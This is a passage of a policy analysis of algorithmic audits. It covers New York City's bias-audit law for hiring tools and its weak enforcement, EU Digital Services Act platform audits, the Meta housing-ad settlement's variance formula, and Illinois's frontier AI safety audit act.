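Null compliance also affects the yearly renewals. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but located successors for only 13 of them. The employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using the tool or ignored the deadline.

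None of the reports that Wright and colleagues examined explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Auditors don't even have to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. Applicants who understand the ratio still can't compare the software with the employer's human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers publish nothing comparable about them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

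Some companies offered simpler, more flattering interpretations of their audits. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor whose audit supposedly ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. This is close to what critics call audit-washing, because the company gets a verdict that neither the law nor the data supports.

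### Why a poor ratio is risky to publish

No impact ratio, however low, violates Local Law 144, but employers must publish the figures a lawyer would want at the start of a discrimination case. The law expressly allows applicants to sue under other laws and the city's Commission on Human Rights to act. No federal agency has promised not to act against employers who publish their results under a local law. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact claims has since reduced one source of risk, but private lawsuits remain possible.

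The employer has to weigh this against the city's fines, which the City of New York's penalty schedule sets at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation. At one violation a day, a full year comes to 375 + 1,350 + (363 × 1,500) = $546,225. The total could be higher, because failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation and the law is unclear about whether the city should count by tool, by job or by applicant.

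These fines are significant. For comparison, the EEOC settled its first case about bias in hiring software, against iTutorGroup, for $365,000 in 2023. But employers seem unlikely to have to pay them. In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.6, and its lawyers estimate that publishing it would add five percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit costing a million dollars. The expected cost of publishing is $50,000, so withholding the audit is cheaper if the chance of a full year's fines is below about 9%.

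An employer that thinks this way may prefer not to commission an audit, because a plaintiff could try to obtain even a private report. The law firm DLA Piper suggests in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the review itself out of court.

### What withholding does to the public record

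Withholding would distort the published figures as well as reduce their number. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and 50 of them have at least one ratio below 0.8. If only 10 of those 50 publish their audits but 40 of the other 50 do, 20% of the published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% across all 100 employers.

The published ratios look good. Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct reports among the 18, because some employers had posted the same one. The reports contained 386 ratios, of which nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. About 98% were therefore at or above 0.8, although the paper also gives a figure of 96%. Auditors had left out a fifth of the ratios under the rule for small groups, and most of those omitted concerned Indigenous people.

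Auditors interviewed for the companion study, *Auditing Work*, said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. The contrast with the published reports is suggestive, but the auditors were describing tools, while the figure from the reports counts ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, and a tool violates the rule if even one is too low, so the nine low ratios could have come from anywhere between one and nine of the 13 reports. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one low ratio in about half of a larger set of audits, so employers don't withhold every poor result.

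One more direct clue is that an employer removed its report before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have had a good reason, such as no longer using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

Selective publication also makes trends hard to interpret. If the city made all 100 employers in the example publish the following year, the share of published audits with a low ratio would rise from 20% to 50%, even if no tool had changed. A newspaper could reasonably but wrongly report that hiring software had become more biased. An official who wanted good headlines would therefore have little reason to enforce the law.

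### Enforcement by complaint

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. Just before enforcement began, it issued guidance that asks applicants for the name and type of the tool, any notice the employer gave, and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer ignored the law would have received no notice, and so might not know that the employer used a tool, let alone its name. Complaints are therefore least likely to identify the employers who disclose nothing.

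In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), acknowledged that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the job. Mayuga also said the department had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". A company blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years.

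Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for a complaint before investigating. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. The law's text fits the Comptroller's view better. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct any violation and doesn't mention needing a complaint first, though it provides no special powers to demand documents.

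### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". The state auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and tested the complaint system. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, never reached the department, and the company blog gives the numbers as nine of 12. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline sent one caller to the employer the complaint was about. Because many complaints may not have reached the department, a low number of them is weak evidence that employers were complying.

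The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff also reviewed these companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help with these decisions, although it could have consulted the office.

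The comparison is a rare case in which someone checked the work of the agency that oversees the auditors by reviewing the same material again, much as the engineers in Gujarat re-checked the chimneys. The 17 were potential violations rather than proven ones, and one company could account for several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain the gap between one and 17.

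The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. These employers had already published something, so they were probably among the more compliant. Neither review could have identified an employer that used a covered tool without disclosing it.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that sells these audits, report that the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to:

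- explain how to file a complaint, train its staff and track each complaint to its conclusion
- consult the technology office and review published audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documentation in its investigations.

The department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

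That reply offers little reassurance, because the department would have such evidence only if it received complaints or went looking, and the hotline lost most of the test complaints. Better reviews of published audits should improve those audits, but they won't do much about employers who publish nothing. They could even discourage publishing, because an employer that posts a flawed audit now invites scrutiny that a competitor can avoid by not posting one.

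### After the Comptroller's audit

DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they might face more investigations and higher penalties, and the company blog predicted the same. Law firms and compliance companies sell help with this problem, so their forecasts are not independent evidence that the city became stricter. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers.

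The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, had no archive of audits and no list of enforcement actions that month. It still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023. The department may have investigated or settled cases without listing them there, but an employer deciding whether to publish a poor ratio would find nothing on the page to suggest that withholding it was risky.

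The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study has access to employers' internal records, it could estimate how many employers use covered tools, a number that is needed to calculate a compliance rate and that no one has had. If it relies on published audits, it will run into null compliance again, because a missing audit can mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply to it.

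### Public data and an auditing trade

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that outsiders can now see selection rates for many hiring tools, when almost nothing was public before. Most of the criticism in this section and the earlier ones depends on documents that employers would not have published voluntarily, so even a weak disclosure law can help people see how to strengthen it.

The law also created work for auditors. Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI together produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Firms like these have learned how to get records out of vendors and what employers' data look like, and that experience could be useful under a stricter law. But they have also learned what clients will pay for, and a firm that has spent three years producing reports that nobody checks may not be well prepared for regulatory review.

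Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is inside companies. To decide whether they are covered, employers have to find out what their tools do, how recruiters use them and whether the tools are needed. One company's decision to stop using automated tools for New York jobs is some evidence of this. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be less fair, and no law requires anyone to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

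A tighter law would preserve the benefits inside companies, and the worst gaps in coverage seem fixable. Wright and colleagues propose covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Employers could then no longer decide whether the law covers their software, but they would also lose the incentive to rely on it less. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and to keep old audits available in a standard format.

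A register would work better if employers that consider their scoring software exempt also had to file a short declaration explaining why. The city could then check a random sample of the declarations against what those employers actually do, since it would be much easier to prove that a declaration is false than that an audit is missing.

Getting employers to publish poor results is harder. Some protection from lawsuits would encourage them, but broad immunity would take evidence away from the applicants the law is meant to help. A narrower protection could prevent plaintiffs from using a newly published ratio for, say, six months while the employer fixes the tool. Applicants the tool had already rejected could reasonably object to the delay.

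## Two comparisons: criteria left open in Europe and fixed by a court settlement with Meta

New York City chose a metric for its auditors but no threshold. The European Union asks auditors to judge whether the largest online platforms meet broad legal duties, and for many of those duties it sets neither a metric nor a threshold. The US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements led to both, in the form of a formula and a set of percentages that Meta had to reach.

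### The European audit duty

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms, and the strictest apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service met its duties under the act and kept any commitments it made under codes of conduct. Some of the duties concern recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees.

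Every year, each service must also assess the "systemic risks" it creates, and the auditor examines that assessment. According to Dahlgren and Wagner (2025), these risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to human rights, effects on elections and gender-based violence. The service must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The act doesn't define how much risk to an election can remain before those measures count as unreasonable.

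The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) adds rules for performing the audits. It requires a "reasonable level of assurance", the accountants' term for high but not absolute confidence. Under the IAASB's framework, an auditor can give that assurance only if there is a suitable criterion to audit against. A duty to take reasonable measures against risks to elections probably isn't a suitable criterion until someone makes it more specific.

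The auditor gives one of three opinions. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, "positive" means the service complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor suggests improvements, and "negative" means it did not comply. Under Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), any opinion other than a plain "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable. An auditor who can't examine something, or can't reach an opinion on it, must explain why, in what accountants call a disclaimer.

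The service has three months to publish the report, and the European Commission expects it to answer the auditor's recommendations in a separate document. When it presented the audit rules, the Commission said the published reports would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny".

### Where the benchmarks came from

The delegated regulation gives more detail on procedure than on what counts as compliance. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) quotes the regulation's definition of an audit procedure, which covers any technique the auditor applies, including "the choice and application of methodologies".

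Platforms supplied some of the missing benchmarks themselves. The regulation requires each platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Some of the first audit reports disclosed these benchmarks, which at least lets readers argue that they are too low. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) mostly criticizes those reports but counts the disclosures among their useful features.

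Readers who don't know which benchmark the auditor used can easily misread the result. Suppose two platforms both have to handle reports of illegal content promptly. One aims to review 90% of them within 24 hours, and the other aims for 90% within a week. If the first reviews 85% in 24 hours and the second reviews 91% in a week, an auditor who uses each platform's own benchmark will fail the faster platform and pass the slower one. Audits of AI developers against their own safety frameworks have the same weakness.

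An auditor can at least measure a response time, but for systemic risks the auditor first has to decide what to look at. *Auditing Recommender Systems* proposed starting from specific risk scenarios. One scenario might be a recommender that leads a 14-year-old from fitness videos to videos that promote eating disorders. An auditor could test for this with accounts that imitate teenagers and count the harmful videos they are shown. The count would provide a metric, but somebody would still have to decide what number is acceptable.

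By September 2026 platforms had published two rounds of audits, yet *Click, Branch, Audit* said that methodological frameworks for assessing systemic risks were still missing. It also notes that the act calls for in-depth, case-by-case analysis. This makes sense for services as different as an encyclopedia and a marketplace, but it makes their audit results harder to compare.

### Two rounds of opinions

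Nineteen services published audits in the first round, which ended in November 2024. All but Wikipedia received negative opinions, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact, a magazine that the accounting firm KPMG publishes in the Netherlands. In the second round, a year later, 23 services were in scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 negative opinions, one positive (the adult site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat), which accounts for 21 of the 23.

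A finer count shows much more compliance and progress than these counts, which suggest near-total failure and almost no improvement. KPMG (2026) found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, while positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15% and negative ones from 11% to 6%. These percentages must refer to individual duties, since nearly every service's overall opinion was negative.

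Both counts can be right if one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, as the first-round results suggest. Suppose an auditor checks 30 duties, each with an independent 11% chance of a negative conclusion. The service then has a 97% chance of failing at least one. If the chance for each duty falls to 6%, that figure is still 84%, so the overall opinion is likely to stay negative even after a large improvement.

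It also hides how serious the failures are. The DSA calls both "adverse" and "qualified" opinions negative, and Compact notes that the negative reports of the first round included both. In accounting, an adverse opinion means the problems are pervasive, while a qualified opinion means things are in order apart from particular matters.

The detailed reports are more useful. X (2025) published an 86-page report that lists the auditor's test procedures, gives their results, and reaches separate conclusions for the parts of each article. This is far more than New York employers have to disclose. But the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is hard to interpret. Some of it probably reflects real improvement, because platforms had a year to act on their auditors' recommendations. Auditors may also have become more lenient, or platforms may have chosen benchmarks they could meet, and nobody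 held the standard constant between the two rounds.

Auditors can also differ over how to check narrower duties. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audit reports on three of these: limits on profiling minors, transparency about recommender systems, and limits on advertising that uses sensitive data. They observe that little is known about how auditors work or how effective the audits are. To check the advertising rule, one auditor might read the platform's policy and confirm that its advertising menu offers no health categories. Another might create accounts that read about diabetes every day and record the ads they receive, which could reveal violations that the first auditor missed.

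An auditor may sometimes have good reason not to reach a conclusion. KPMG reports that Commission investigations still limited overall conclusions in the second round. If an auditor approves something the Commission is investigating, the Commission may contradict the auditor a few months later. Declining to conclude is prudent, but it leaves the public without an independent opinion on the matters that worry the regulator most.

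### A formula for housing advertisements

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) ended a lawsuit that accused Meta of discriminating in how it targeted and delivered housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

The lawsuit partly concerned skew in ad delivery that advertisers had not requested. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta runs an auction for each chance to show someone an ad. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will act on the ad, then adds a score for the ad's quality. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad for a flat, men will see it more often, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

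The VRS is meant to correct this while the ad is running. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system calculates how all the ads shown to these people were divided between men and women and between racial groups. As the housing ad runs, the system compares this baseline with the division of the ad's own impressions, meaning the times it appeared on someone's screen. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together.

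The remaining gap is the variance:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of the ad's impressions|

Suppose the eligible impressions are 60% White, 20% Black, 12% Hispanic and 8% other, and the ad's impressions are 68%, 14%, 11% and 7%. The differences are 8, 6, 1 and 1 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 8%. Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions from White users to the other groups to match the baseline.

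Meta's user database doesn't record race, so the company estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes, a method New York's later guidance would not allow in a bias audit. It uses the sex that users state in their profiles.

### How the parties set the targets

The settlement contained no targets. It gave Meta and the Justice Department until December 2022 to agree on them. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and both sides would have returned to their earlier legal positions. They reached agreement after a short extension. The targets are in the U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the court of January 9, 2023, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023).

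While the parties negotiated, Meta had to brief the department every month on the system's test results. The department therefore knew roughly what Meta could achieve when it accepted the targets. This probably kept the targets realistic, but it also carries the risk Bogen wants to avoid by advising that thresholds be set before testing.

Each target is the minimum share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 5% or 10%. The table compares the targets with the results in the reviewer's first and fifth reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (Guidehouse, 2023 and 2024).

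| Housing ads | Variance limit | Target for April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions, sex | 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions, sex | 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions, estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions, estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
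| More than 1,000 impressions, sex | 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions, sex | 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions, estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions, estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, with margins of 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points in the first period and 3.4 to 8.0 in the fifth. Guidehouse also verified compliance in the three periods between. Because the formula stayed the same, readers can see that the results improved as the targets rose.

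The public record is incomplete, however. The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, which left time for ten full reporting periods. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, with results only through August 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no docket filing after January 2023, so apparently neither side had asked the court to settle a dispute by that update.

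### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the Justice Department had to consent, and the court would have chosen the reviewer if the two sides had disagreed. The reviewer was not allowed to have worked for either side on the case and had to disclose any other work for them in the previous five years. If Meta had refused to hand over information, that dispute could have gone to the court too. New York employers face none of these constraints when they choose an auditor.

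If Meta missed a target, it would at first only have had to explain the failure and describe a remedy. After two failures in a row, which would take eight months, the parties could begin a dispute process that might end in court.

For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the total impressions for each group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances. Its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on every target. This rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic, but both calculations used Meta's totals. Guidehouse had no access to records of individual users or impressions. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse also didn't run test ads, so it had limited means of checking the totals.

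Guidehouse partly made up for this by inventing about 10,000 people with realistic surnames and ZIP codes and asking Meta to process them. Meta's estimates of their race were close to Guidehouse's. The estimation method gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group, but the exercise also showed that the formula does not set a cut-off for assigning people to groups. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds 50%, and Guidehouse cites literature that supports cut-offs between 50% and 60%.

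In its own calculations, which left out the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy, Guidehouse found that 96.0% of the invented ads had a racial variance within 10% at the 50% cut-off, compared with 59.5% at the 60% cut-off. The test shows that two defensible procedures can produce very different results even when the parties have agreed on a metric and a threshold. Because the ads were artificial, it doesn't show that Meta's real ads would have missed their targets at 60%. Guidehouse accepted 50% as reasonable, and Meta had described that choice in a 2021 white paper, before the settlement.

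In this test, the noise made Meta's results look worse, lowering the share within 10% to 85.3% on average. In the fifth report, Guidehouse also calculated the most that sampling problems and missing information could have inflated the real results. This maximum was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets. New York's bias audits would be much more informative if auditors made the same calculation for applicants of unknown race or sex.

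### Meeting the targets without fairer ads

Even when variance is measured accurately, an ad can stay within the 10% limit despite a serious disparity. In the example with a variance of 8%, Black users receive 70% of their baseline share and White users receive 113%. The ratio is 0.62, well below four-fifths. If Black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions, an ad that never reaches any of them can have a variance of exactly 10%. Both ads would exceed the stricter 5% limit, but a smaller share of ads has to meet it. From December 2023, 39% of the larger ads could exceed it for race.

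Imana and colleagues identify several other gaps. The formula counts impressions rather than people, so with an even baseline, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. It also allows "leveling down". If an ad appears 600 times to men and 400 times to women, Meta could remove the variance by cutting the men's impressions to 400, which would help nobody.

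The targets count all ads equally, whatever their size, so Meta could in principle meet them with small ads and leave the largest unchanged. In a sample of roughly 33,000 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. They don't claim that Meta met the targets this way, but they suggest that the reviewer check the sizes of the ads that miss the limits.

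*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the VRS covers neither combinations of race and sex nor other characteristics, such as disability. An ad shown to 50 Black men and 50 White women could look balanced by sex and by race even though no Black women saw it.

Imana and colleagues also tested the system by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which activates the VRS, and once without the label. They used ads for products such as golf, insurance and university courses, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. At $20 an ad, the 36 pairs cost $1,440.

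Without the VRS, racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This agrees with Guidehouse's findings, but the check is not quite independent because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS. Those ads naturally lie close to their own average.

Their findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching a given number cost 12% more. Each pair used two separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the difference. In four of six tests with an ad for hair products, both groups in the comparison saw the ad less. Guidehouse received no cost data, and the settlement didn't require it to consider cost.

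Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (January 2023) announced that the company would extend the VRS to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label. The test used only one ad, but it suggests that the VRS changed the racial makeup of audiences much less in the areas where no one had set a target.

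### How much the fixed criterion explains

Broadly, a fixed criterion seems to make compliance checkable, while an open one covers more ground but gives results that are hard to compare. But the two cases also differ in other ways. The Justice Department had one defendant and a lawsuit it could resume. European auditors examine about two dozen services, which would be hard to compare even with good criteria. A fairer test would check whether auditors agree more often about the DSA's precise duties than about its open ones.

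The settlement's criteria could be checked, but they were also incomplete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* said that the VRS would "substantially reduce" variances, and the evidence supports that. The evidence doesn't show that more people from disadvantaged groups saw housing ads, which is closer to what the lawsuit was about. An auditor required to judge whether delivery was fair, without fixed criteria, could have asked about reach and cost, whereas Guidehouse had to verify the agreed percentages.

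The fixed formula did make the settlement easier to criticise. Because Meta and the department had published it, outsiders could work out what it missed, test the system cheaply and propose specific changes. Imana and colleagues suggest measuring the people reached, setting separate targets for large and small ads, and preventing the total number of impressions from falling. When a European auditor calls a platform's measures reasonable, critics often don't know what the auditor would have considered unreasonable.

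European regulators could apply the settlement's approach to some of the DSA's duties. They could give platforms a deadline to agree on a common metric and threshold for something measurable, such as how quickly they review reports of illegal content, and impose their own if the platforms didn't agree. Platforms would then concentrate on whatever the metric measured, so auditors would still need the freedom to report other problems. A common threshold for effects on elections would probably be arbitrary for now. Auditors could describe their tests and findings in detail, but they are still expected to give an opinion under Article 37.

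## What the first frontier AI audit laws ask an auditor to check

In Illinois, each large AI developer will write much of the standard that its own auditor applies. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add another outside reviewer for the biggest companies to judge whether the framework is good enough.

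### The Illinois audit

The act's audit duty applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties to have a framework and an audit both begin on January 1, 2028. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days before its audit duty starts. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 1, 2028.

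The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from its internal use of its models. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains this duty. The same section requires the developer to produce a transparency report with each new model and to give the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

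The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to that one section. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported a serious incident to the state within 72 hours or protected whistleblowers, because those duties are elsewhere in the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi and colleagues instead describe an audit of compliance with the whole act.

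The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't limit consulting work or repeat appointments, so the auditor still has the usual incentive to please the client. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since accountants may lack the technical knowledge, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

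The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits have good reasons behind them, since a detailed account of how a model failed a biological weapons test would be worth stealing. But an auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to defend a finding six months later, and nobody could re-check the work from the auditor's files. The act also mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to interview engineers or test the model would have to argue that the word covers those too.

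The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. Disclosing the information reviewed is an improvement on New York City's published bias audits, which usually left out what access the auditor had.

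### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) mentions only a published summary and a copy for the state on request. The act's clause about requests is in addition to the duty to send the report unasked, and it also concerns the redacted version.

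The developer decides what to redact. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with a law, and the developer must describe and justify it as far as those concerns allow. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold one occasionally. The attorney general could perhaps obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the developer may have redacted the passage that would provide them.

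Only the attorney general can seek penalties for skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavorable audit carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general could use it to decide what to investigate.

From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. This avoids one of New York City's mistakes, because the list will show which companies should be publishing audits, though it may omit companies that don't accept that the act covers them.

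### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean today

The act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name a standard or a body to write one. US accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, but not how many attempts a model should get in a hacking test.

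Auditors could use standards and experience from related fields. The IAASB's general assurance standard, which one of New York's bias auditors followed, applies to subjects other than accounts, and US accountants have similar rules for reporting on compliance with a law or contract. ISO/IEC 42001 provides criteria for a company's AI policies and procedures. Latham & Watkins suggest that firms with experience of cybersecurity audits could develop the expertise in time. All of this would help an auditor establish whether a test took place and who approved the release of a model, but not whether the test was any good. The term "best practices" is even less definite, because nobody is responsible for deciding which practices are best.

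The word "substantially" needs a standard as well. Accountants treat an error as material if it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts, and they often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit. Auditors have no such rule for skipped safety tests. Counting the tests is not enough, because a developer that ran 19 of the 20 it promised may have skipped the one for biological weapons.

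The IAASB's rules could also push developers toward less strict auditors, which the legislators may not have foreseen. Under those rules, a vague framework isn't a suitable criterion, so a strict auditor might decline to audit it. The developer would still be legally required to have an audit, and would look for an auditor willing to do it.

### How a vague framework can beat a precise one

Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and both have frameworks that mention testing for help with biological weapons.

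| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework promises | "Appropriate" tests before major releases | Four named tests, 50 attempts at each task, finished 14 days before release |
| What the developer did | Two tests, ten attempts at each task, finished the day before release | Four tests, 50 attempts at each task, finished nine days before release |
| Likely audit finding | Substantial compliance | A deviation on timing |

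Developer B tested more thoroughly and finished earlier, but only B's audit records a deviation. The auditor may decide that the five-day deviation is immaterial. Otherwise B must publish the finding and may face a penalty. Its lawyers will then suggest replacing "14 days" with "in good time". The act allows this if B publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Under the new wording, B could test less the following year and have fewer deviations recorded.

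Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) warns developers that they may be liable if their practices differ from their published commitments. The easiest way for developers to reduce that risk is to commit to less.

The act offers some protection against this. A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, so an auditor could find that a framework without any real threshold violates the act. But the act requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, and doesn't say how detailed the description must be. The auditor could also criticise A's internal controls because employees can't apply a word like "appropriate" consistently. And the frameworks are public, so anyone can compare their promises. A careful reader would learn more from B's deviation than from A's clean report, but someone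 who saw only the two summaries would probably think A had done better.

### Frontier models that fall below the compute threshold

The audit may also miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

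Illinois counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10^25, which is just below the threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would put the model over the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

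A company that has trained one model above the compute threshold is covered, but its framework only has to apply to models above the threshold. Suppose it offers an older model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a newer, more capable one trained with 8 × 10^25. It can lawfully leave the newer model out of its framework, and the auditor would then have no commitments about that model to check. The company might well include it anyway, since leaving out its best model would look odd. A company whose models all fall below the threshold is not required to have an audit, however capable they are.

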